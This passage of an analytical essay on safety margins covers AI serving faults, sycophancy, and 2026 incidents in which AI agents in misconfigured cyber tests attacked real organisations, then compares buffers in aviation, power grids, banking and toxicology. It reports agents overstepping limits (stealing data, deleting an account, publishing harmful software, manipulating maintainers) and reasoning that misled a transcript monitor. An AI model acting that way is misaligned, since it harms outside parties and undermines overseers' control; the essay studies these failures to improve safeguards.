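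In its first public notice, which Willison (2025) recorded in *Anthropic status* on 9 September, Anthropic said the fault affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. It later reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. The two statements are compatible. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of being affected at least once. If the chance per request is 16%, someone who sends only two has a 29% chance.

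This calculation assumes that requests are independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user who had reached the wrong server usually stayed there. The bad answers were therefore concentrated among fewer people, who received far more of them than average. Other users saw nothing wrong, and the reports that reached Anthropic contradicted one another.

Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to the load-balancing change. They deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the fix reached the last platform on 18 September.

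### A workaround that concealed another fault

Two more faults overlapped with the first. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a piece of code might contain an obvious error. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days.

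The third fault dated back to December 2024, when engineers found that Claude's software on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token when choosing the next word. The software calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates programs for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. Two steps could then rank different tokens highest, which caused the software to drop the most probable one. The engineers added a workaround.

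On 26 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed a proper fix for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in *approximate top-k*, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. With certain settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The workaround had given Claude a safety margin that nobody knew about, so nobody could have accounted for its loss.

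This fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic reversed the change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and early releases to small groups did not expose the three faults. According to the company, one reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that marks only the final answer may miss it. The company also cites noisy tests, privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported, and the different symptoms each fault produced on different platforms.

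### Tests that can block a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability or a problematic personality as a reason to stop a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add a test for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

Giving testers more say need not delay releases much. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year. If it had delayed each one by two weeks because a tester was uneasy, the delays would have totaled ten weeks.

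Later evidence on sycophancy is encouraging. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions. But these comparisons are between whole generations of models, so the release tests may explain only part of the improvement.

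Digital Trends also mentions at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. The lawsuits are poor evidence about the April update, because it was live for only a few days before the rollback and people used other versions of the model for far longer.

A release test only covers behaviour that someone thought to test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault with a similar cause. The reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often in its answers. Users and employees noticed the habit, which OpenAI contrasts with faults that make a test fail.

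The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its average response mentioned them about 78 times as often as the average response without it. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, partly because OpenAI probably reused some of the model's answers as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the model's mentions of goblins there.

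To find the cause, OpenAI compared how its reward signals scored answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with the creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. This is essentially the measurement suggested above for flattery, which shows that it is feasible. However, OpenAI made the comparison after the habit had spread, and a developer who wants to make it before training needs to know which trait to look for.

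### Staged rollouts and continuous checks

Cloudflare's outage showed the value of releasing changes in stages, but a crash is much easier to notice than a worse answer. OpenAI's A/B test served as a first stage, and the users in it approved of the flattery. Anthropic's small test groups did not expose the faults affecting Claude either. A staged rollout would probably have helped most with Grok, whose posts were public and plainly unacceptable. If the old instructions had first affected only 1% of replies, staff could have found them after much less harm.

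Anthropic's main remedy was to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. Whether this catches a routing fault depends on how the company samples the answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones. A test of n questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), and a drop stands out from chance if it is about twice as large. Compared with a known score of 80%, the test needs roughly this many questions:

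| What the test samples | Drop in accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 0.08 points | 1,000,000 |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted | 1.6 points | 2,500 |
| Short requests on long-context servers only | 10 points | 64 |

A small test of each server group could have found the problem within a day, if it included sending short requests to the long-context group. A continuous test of average quality would have been nearly useless in early August.

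Claude Code provided a partial test of these remedies in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of complaints to three changes:

| Change to Claude Code | In effect (2026) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, which by mistake continued at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
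| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

The lower reasoning effort was a deliberate tradeoff that users disliked, and Anthropic had announced it in the product. The other two changes did unintended damage despite careful testing. The faulty deletion, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive, passed human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change hid the fault in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The instruction about length had gone through weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction at once.

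Anthropic could immediately rule out faults in the servers and the core software that runs the model, which the 2025 remedies were meant to protect. That suggests some progress, though the company doesn't credit those remedies. The new faults were in the product built around the model, where Anthropic's checks were weaker. The company has promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt broadly. It also promised a waiting period and gradual rollout for changes that might make the model less capable, and said more employees will use the exact version customers have.

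Anthropic was still slow to detect the problems caused by the first two changes. Complaints again looked like normal variation at first, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' own use initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic withdrew the instruction about length after four days, but it found that fault while already investigating the others, so the quick withdrawal is weak evidence that its routine checks had improved.

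## AI agents that reached real systems from misconfigured tests in 2026

An AI agent can act on its mistakes, and a single setting can determine how far its actions reach. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that should have run in a sealed environment. OpenAI, Meta and Google had similar cases. All of these cases arose in tests run by the same contractor, a security company called Irregular.

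### A simulated target and an open connection

Developers use these tests to measure how well a model can attack computer systems and to decide, before release, which safeguards it needs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each agent faced a capture-the-flag challenge, in which it had to break into a machine on a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". Anthropic had switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in its public products because they would have hidden what the models could do, but the models kept their ordinary safety training.

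Every prompt told the agent that it had no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and the machines were connected to the internet. The prompts also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag, so an agent that failed to find it inside the simulated network could keep looking outside it.

Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their test environment and had attacked the company Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic stopped its cyber tests and started reviewing 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April. The first two organisations it contacted had not noticed the incidents.

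Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a January incident that that review missed. The company found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it ended |
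|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered an outside system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The run used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
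| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Entered an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic rated the Opus 4.7 case the most serious in its effects because the model had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Luck limited the harm from Mythos 5. The public registry that hosted the software removed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

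### One contractor and four developers

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of the fictional target. As in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's instructions said there was no internet access. The two cases are so similar that both companies may have used the same challenge, though neither names the site.

Three days later, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a Meta model Irregular was testing had also compromised an outside organisation. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) identifies the model as Muse Spark. Google's case became public later.

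Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from August, attributes all the incidents disclosed by then to one underlying issue that came from a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Both accounts could be right if Irregular means a common environment in which several challenges ran. Irregular was the contractor for all four developers, but its statement predates the disclosure of the Google case, so the evidence for a shared configuration covers only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

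The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents to the evaluation supply chain rather than to several independent model failures. The arithmetic partly supports this reading. If four developers each built their own test environment, and each environment had a 1% chance of an unnoticed connection to real systems, the chance that all four had one would be 1 in 100 million. If all four relied on one contractor's environment, the chance would be 1%. Four affected companies are therefore weak evidence that such connections are common in test environments.

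METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is consistent with the fault being confined to Irregular, but the scan may have missed incidents, since Anthropic's first scan missed one.

### How an unchanged test became dangerous

A few years ago, the same wrong setting would probably have done no harm, because an agent that loses track of its task after a few steps can't break into a company, even with a working connection. Both the isolation of the environment and the agent's limited ability protected the tests, though only the isolation was deliberate.

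In the first section's terms, the load is the agent's skill, and the capacity is the skill needed to break into the least protected system within reach. The margin between them shrank with every new model, even if nobody changed the test environment. OpenAI similarly attributes the incidents to test controls combined with the models' advancing capabilities. Anthropic concedes that a test with only fictional targets may look low-risk and that developers need to change how they assess such threats.

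The capacity was already low, because the internet contains many poorly protected systems. The agents in Anthropic's first three incidents needed only basic, well-known methods. The internal research model examined about 9,000 possible targets before it found a way into one. If one system in 5,000 were weak enough for an agent to enter, an agent that gave up after ten would have a 0.2% chance of finding one, while an agent that examined 9,000 would have about an 83% chance. Greater persistence can therefore use up the margin without any gain in technical skill.

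Long tasks also become feasible quite suddenly. The Mythos 5 run had nearly 1,900 actions, and Anthropic's seven runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Consider an invented task of 1,000 steps in which any mistake is fatal:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.2% | 13.5% |
| 0.1% | 37% |

In this simplified calculation, which ignores that real agents recover from many mistakes, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step is about 8,500 times as likely to finish the task. Someone who had watched the weaker model fail every time would have had no reason to check the network settings.

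The overall risk is the chance that a run has an open connection by mistake, multiplied by the chance that the agent does harm in a connected run. Suppose the first chance is one in 100 and the second, for a weak agent, is one in 10,000. Harm then occurs in one run out of a million, so 141,006 runs would produce an average of 0.14 harmful ones. If a stronger agent does harm in one connected run out of 100, the average rises to 14, even though the isolation is just as reliable as before.

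Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have obtained access, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be converted into a risk per connected run, because some of those runs may not have had an open connection.

Developers set capability thresholds above which a model requires stronger safeguards, but these thresholds offer limited help with misconfigured tests. The tests measure how capable a model is, so the test environment has to be safe before anyone knows the results.

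### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers normally respond to a shrinking margin by adding layers. Two independent safeguards that each fail one time in 100 fail together only one time in 10,000. The gain is much smaller if they share a cause of failure. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails, and c the share of its failures that come from a cause that disables the other as well. The chance that both fail is then approximately

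c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. With p = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. They add up to 0.00108, or about one time in 900, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of that risk.

| Safeguards | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
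| Two | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two | 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| Three | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Two | 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |

Adding a third safeguard barely reduces the risk if the common cause disables it too. Removing most of the common cause cuts the risk to less than a fifth.

The failures in the Irregular tests shared several causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The prompt was not an independent layer, because its statement that there was no internet access rested on the same mistaken assumption. Once the isolation had failed, that statement gave the agents a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Monitoring was also limited, since Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs.

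Anthropic later tested how an existing monitor, which uses a language model to read transcripts after a run, would have judged the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The same faulty reasoning could therefore lead the agent to take actions it would otherwise have avoided and keep the monitor from flagging them.

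### A wrong setting or a fault of judgement

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had received instructions to attack and false information about the internet, and the connection was already open. The most recent of the three models had also stopped when it realised that its target was real. Irregular likewise stressed in a statement to Semafor that there had been no "sandbox escape".

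Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of that interpretation. It now attributes the behaviour to the wrong setting, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way allows the model to continue) and recklessness (a readiness to do harm to finish a narrow task). The company said it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident without the surrounding conversation. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the runs from critical points, changed what the agent saw, and recorded how often it acted against the outside system:

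| Model | Change to the replay | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the system was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Direct statement that the system was real | About 45% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record of a long-established business | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

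The rates for Opus 4.7 include replays in which it only read public pages, but the two models still failed differently. With stronger evidence that the target was real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 stated that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet the model continued just as often. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. It questioned whether the attack was permitted in only 1.5% of replays.

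The internal research model's restraint in the real run, which was Anthropic's most reassuring observation from July, may have been partly luck. When researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. ComplexDiscovery reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but no resulting harm. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used invented identities to influence its maintainers. According to Kumari's summary of reviews from 23 October, the model persisted in AISI's follow-up tests even when told that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. In Anthropic's replays,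 it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

A wrong network setting can't explain this case, but the setup did have a flaw. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. The large difference between models under similar conditions is the stronger evidence for a fault in Mythos 5.

The January incident supports the opposite reading, because a working quit command would probably have prevented the breach. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second wrong setting, this time in Anthropic's own test software, blocked the command. The model eventually looked elsewhere, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Its judgement was also poor, since it never asked whether it had permission to enter the systems it found.

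The evidence best fits a combination of both causes, in proportions that vary by case. The setting was necessary for the Irregular breaches, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But the setting alone doesn't explain them, because an agent with better judgement would have stopped at the first clear sign that it had reached a real company.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, though its September findings are more credible because they are less flattering than its July ones. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that the company had withheld its logs and failed to answer most of his questions. He also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. A week later, Anthropic answered part of the criticism by publishing the results of its experiments and the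 Mythos 5 transcript.

METR has an agreement to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and transcripts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report METR published on 5 November is separate from that investigation.

### What the fixes would prevent

If the wrong setting was the main problem, the most important change is to isolation. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify the block before every evaluation. Testers should also have the model itself look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. This measures the safety margin against the model's current ability, which a checklist written for an earlier generation can't do. But the model could miss a flaw in the trial and find it during one of thousands of later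 runs.

Two easy changes help under either reading. First, testers need to confirm that a challenge can be solved, since agents often look elsewhere when they can't reach their target. Second, agents need a reliable way to give up, which may matter just as much. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

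Prompts must now state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that may be false. This would probably have worked for Opus 4.7, whose mistake concerned permission, but it is less reliable for Mythos 5. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule at the start of a prompt may therefore not hold after a thousand actions.

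If judgement was the main problem, training matters more. Mythos 5's final training omitted some exercises that teach models to accept failure, partly because Anthropic staff found the resulting version easier to work with. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. In a simulated challenge with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

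These rates are probably higher than in ordinary tests, because the program running the simulation is meant to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated. Still, a rate near one third is far too high to rely on training instead of isolation.

Live monitoring limits the damage whichever interpretation is correct. Anthropic's new monitor blocks an action before it runs if the agent tries to leave the environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents, but this is a favourable test because the company built the monitor after learning what had happened.

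Monitoring matters most when a test can't be isolated. Some tests, like AISI's, need internet access to be realistic, which leaves only monitoring and the model's own judgement to keep the agent within its permitted scope. Before such tests of unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves that scope.

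## How bridges, aircraft, power grids and banks set buffers, and what carries over to AI

None of the developers in the Irregular tests had a rule for how much to strengthen a test's isolation as models improve. Other industries have rules for comparable decisions, many of them written after accidents or financial crises. Aircraft and bridge designers multiply the expected load by a factor, and grid operators keep enough in reserve to keep the grid running if any one component fails. Banks hold capital that they may use up in bad years. Toxicologists divide the dose that did animals no harm by 100.

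### Aircraft and bridges

US and European rules require an airliner's structure to carry the *limit load*, the largest load that engineers expect in service, without permanent deformation. The structure must also carry 1.5 times that load, the *ultimate load*, for three seconds without breaking. A large airliner's limit load in a manoeuvre is typically 2.5 times its weight, so its wings have to withstand 3.75 times its weight.

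Manufacturers can check wing strength by bending the wings of a full-size aircraft on the ground. The Boeing 777's wings broke in 1995 at about 1.54 times the limit load. The Airbus A380's broke in 2006 at about 1.45 times, and Airbus had to reinforce them. Both results were within a few percent of the target of 1.5, and a factor this small makes sense only because engineers can predict strength so well. A factor of 2 would make aircraft heavier and flights more expensive.

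The 1.5 safety factor for aircraft is partly a historical accident. Engineers often trace it to the aluminium alloys of the 1930s, which broke at about 1.5 times the stress that permanently deformed them. Carbon fibre behaves differently, but regulators have kept the factor because aircraft built to it have a long record of safe flight.

Modern structural codes use separate factors for load and strength. The American code for highway bridges multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.25 and the weight of traffic by 1.75, because traffic is harder to predict. It then reduces the calculated strength, for example by 10% for a reinforced concrete beam in bending:

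0.9 × strength ≥ 1.25 × structure + 1.75 × traffic

If the structure accounts for 60 of 100 units of expected load and traffic for 40, the beam needs a strength of at least (75 + 70)/0.9, or about 161. If the structure accounts for only 20 and traffic for 80, it needs 183. The overall safety factor rises from 1.61 to 1.83 because traffic, the less certain load, makes up more of the total. The committee behind the code chose the factors to give a reliability index of about 3.5 over 75 years, or a failure probability of roughly 1 in 4,300.

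### Power grids

Grid operators follow the *N−1 rule*, which requires a system of N components to keep working after the sudden loss of any one of them. They also need enough reserve power to replace the largest source that could fail. In continental Europe, operators jointly keep 3,000 megawatts in reserve, about the output of two large nuclear reactors, and can deliver all of it within 30 seconds. North American operators normally have 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after a large loss, then another 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve.

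The rule requires no estimate of how likely each failure is. Single failures are common on a large grid, and one that spreads can black out a country, so operators prepare for all of them. The larger each component's share of the load, the more spare capacity the rule requires. If n equal power lines share a load, each may carry at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity, so that the others can take over if one fails. That limit is 50% for two lines and 90% for ten.

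The N−1 rule protects a power grid against one failure at a time. On 9 August 2019, Britain's grid operator had about 1,000 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the largest single loss it expected. An offshore wind farm, a gas power station and many small generators then disconnected almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The total loss was nearly 1,900 megawatts, and about a million customers lost power.

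### Bank capital

A bank's capital is what would remain of its assets after it had paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors do. Under the international Basel III rules, capital of the highest quality must equal at least 4.5% of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. On top of this minimum, the bank holds a *conservation buffer* of 2.5%. It may use this buffer in a bad year, but then it has to keep more of its profits instead of paying them out as dividends or bonuses:

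| Capital | Share of profits the bank must keep |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No minimum |
| 6.375% to 7% | 40% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 60% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 80% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | 100% |

A bank that starts at 7% and loses 1.5% of its weighted assets falls to 5.5%. It can still lend, but it must retain 80% of its profits until it recovers. Regulators can also require an extra buffer, usually up to 2.5%, when lending is growing fast, and release it in a downturn.

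The economist Charles Goodhart used a story to show why a reserve is no help in an emergency if nobody may use it. A traveller finds one taxi at a station late at night, but the driver refuses the fare because a local rule requires one taxi to be waiting at all times. Bank buffers have a similar problem. Many banks were reluctant to use theirs during the 2020 pandemic, even though regulators encouraged them to. This was probably in part because investors would have seen a shrinking buffer as a sign of weakness.

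### From animal tests to human doses

To set a safe daily limit for people, toxicologists give animals different amounts of a substance, find the highest dose that causes no observable harm and usually divide it by 100. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this factor in 1954. Toxicologists now usually explain it as 10 for the difference between animals and people, multiplied by 10 for differences among people. For the sweetener aspartame, an international expert committee divided the rat dose of 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day by 100 to set a human limit of 40. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms can therefore consume 2,800 milligrams a day, which is at least nine cans of a typical diet drink.

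Unlike the factor for aircraft, this one mainly covers uncertainty about capacity, because nobody can test people by raising the dose until it harms them. Regulators add factors when they know less. US pesticide law, for example, requires another factor of 10 to protect children unless reliable data show that a smaller one is safe. Even a factor of 100 does not guarantee safety. Thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of children, but standard laboratory rats and mice are largely resistant to that effect.

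### The claimed factor of three on the Challenger's seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. Gas had eroded some rings on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. In a test with cut rings, a ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three.

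The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this claim in an appendix to its report. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. He compared the rings to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a load that should do no damage. Such a bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

The arithmetic was correct, but the officials misread both numbers. The load of one third was the deepest erosion so far, from a process that nobody understood well enough to predict how deep the next erosion would be. The capacity came from rings cut with a tool, whereas the rings in flight faced hot gas and, on the last morning, unusual cold that stiffened the rubber.

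A company could make the same mistake with a chatbot. Its policy might allow no harmful answers to a certain kind of request, while a test finds that 1% of answers are harmful. Even if it would take 3% to cause a scandal, the company doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the chatbot already has a fault of unknown size.

### Drift under pressure of cost and workload

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a slower way to lose a buffer in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation works within three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than its staff can accept, and accidents. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move the organisation away from the first two boundaries and therefore towards accidents.

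Each step can be sensible, and most have no visible effect. The first server in the first section's table fails on 0.23% of occasions. If managers see few failures and cut capacity by 3% every quarter, the failure rate rises to 2.2% after a year and 9.7% after two. Rasmussen pointed out that layered safeguards make such drift harder to notice, because one weakened layer causes no accident as long as the others hold.

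*Adapt or Drift* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), the abstract and speaker interview for a talk by the engineering manager Andrew Hatch, applies this model to AI. Companies want cheaper AI agents that do more of the work, and far more code changes are reaching live systems. Hatch says engineers notice poor performance because it sets off alarms, but often consider workload too late. He offers no measurements, so this is an experienced engineer's judgement.

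Better data exist on one source of extra work, the security flaws that engineers have to patch. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports, citing Google's figures, that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. An opinion column in Observer (2026) says that Microsoft's November release fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. The columnist, who works with technology executives, says that the people patching flaws also have to finish existing projects and deliver new AI products, and that often nobody in the company is responsible for all three demands.

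AI's share of this increase is uncertain. The column cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who believes AI accounts for most of it. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year. The true number is probably higher, since public records have no standard label for such flaws. Part of the increase also comes from old flaws that two organisations had been adding to the records, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes. The same article cites a June forecast that teams patching live systems would have a steady workload for the rest of the year.

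Two outages in November 2026 show how routine changes can combine. On 12 November, more than 80% of the servers in a Microsoft 365 gateway stopped responding in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and many people had no email for almost a day. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's explanation. An update from July contained a defect that appeared only under certain loads, and load tests had missed it partly because they focused on weaker machines. About 15 hours before the outage, a normal failover had moved Teams traffic to this gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service, a loss that the spare capacity would have covered if nothing else had gone wrong. The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration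 (FAA) stopped departures nationwide after a contractor replaced a router in Arkansas. The contractor had done such work "thousands of times", the transportation secretary said in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. But only 69 of 400 new routers were in operation, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, so the new equipment had a much shorter record. The FAA's preliminary analysis found that a technician had forced the installation through despite a faulty fibre line, which set off a flood of messages. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* points out that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network. Neither official account blames an AI system, and Microsoft explicitly ruled one out in a statement quoted in *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026). Experts in The Straits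 Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) suspect that the rush to patch flaws found with AI was a factor in the recent outages, but the published causes of these two don't include a rushed security patch. The explanation fits better with the failure of a classified network on 17 November, because the director of national intelligence attributed that failure to a patch.

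When the pace of change increases, more changes are in progress at once, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of changes. Ten simultaneous changes form 45 pairs, while twenty form 190. If every pair has the same small chance of interacting badly, doubling the number of changes roughly quadruples the risk of a bad interaction, even if engineers test each change as carefully as before.

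### Robust to expected disturbances, fragile to others

Jean Carlson and John Doyle, who developed the theory of *highly optimised tolerance* from 1999, argued that careful design, like neglect, can make a system fragile. A designer with limited resources protects a system against the disturbances that seem most likely, which leaves less protection against rare or unforeseen ones. Carlson and Doyle called such systems "robust, yet fragile". One of their models was a forest in which firebreaks limit how far a fire can spread.

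A simplified version needs only a row of 300 trees and nine firebreaks, which divide the row into ten stretches. A spark burns one whole stretch. Ninety percent of sparks fall on the first 60 trees, perhaps because a road runs past them, and 10% on the other 240. The lowest average loss comes from six stretches of 10 trees near the road and four stretches of 60 elsewhere:

| Layout | Average loss per spark | Largest fire | Average loss if the pattern of sparks reverses |
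|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stretches of 30 trees | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Six short and four long stretches | 15 | 60 | 55 |
| Four near the road, six elsewhere | 17.5 | 40 | 37.5 |

The best layout for the expected sparks halves the average loss. But if a new road on the other side reverses the pattern of sparks, this layout loses almost twice as much as the equal one. Developers similarly concentrate chatbot safety training on the requests and languages they expect. As described earlier, GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers far more often in Yoruba than in English.

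The third layout loses 2.5 more trees per spark on average, but its largest fire is a third smaller, so the fragility is partly a choice. Newman, Girvan and Farmer made the same point in 2002, when they added an aversion to large losses to Carlson and Doyle's forest model and the chance of disastrous fires fell sharply.

Safeguards can themselves make a system more fragile. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein considers a proposal to let AI agents respond first when a computer system fails. He expects the agents to solve many ordinary problems. But he predicts that in some complex incident they will make matters worse before a person intervenes, and that the person will then have to understand both the fault and the agents' attempted repairs. He bases this forecast on past accidents to which complex control systems contributed,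 including the crash of Air France flight 447.

### Which conditions AI systems meet

A numerical buffer requires several conditions, starting with a measurable load. Requests per minute and rows in a file are easy to count, and metres of visibility work for cameras. No agreed unit exists for how unusual a conversation is or how skilled an agent is at breaking into computers. The size of a change to a model's weights can be measured, but it can mislead because a small change in one direction can do more damage than a large one in another.

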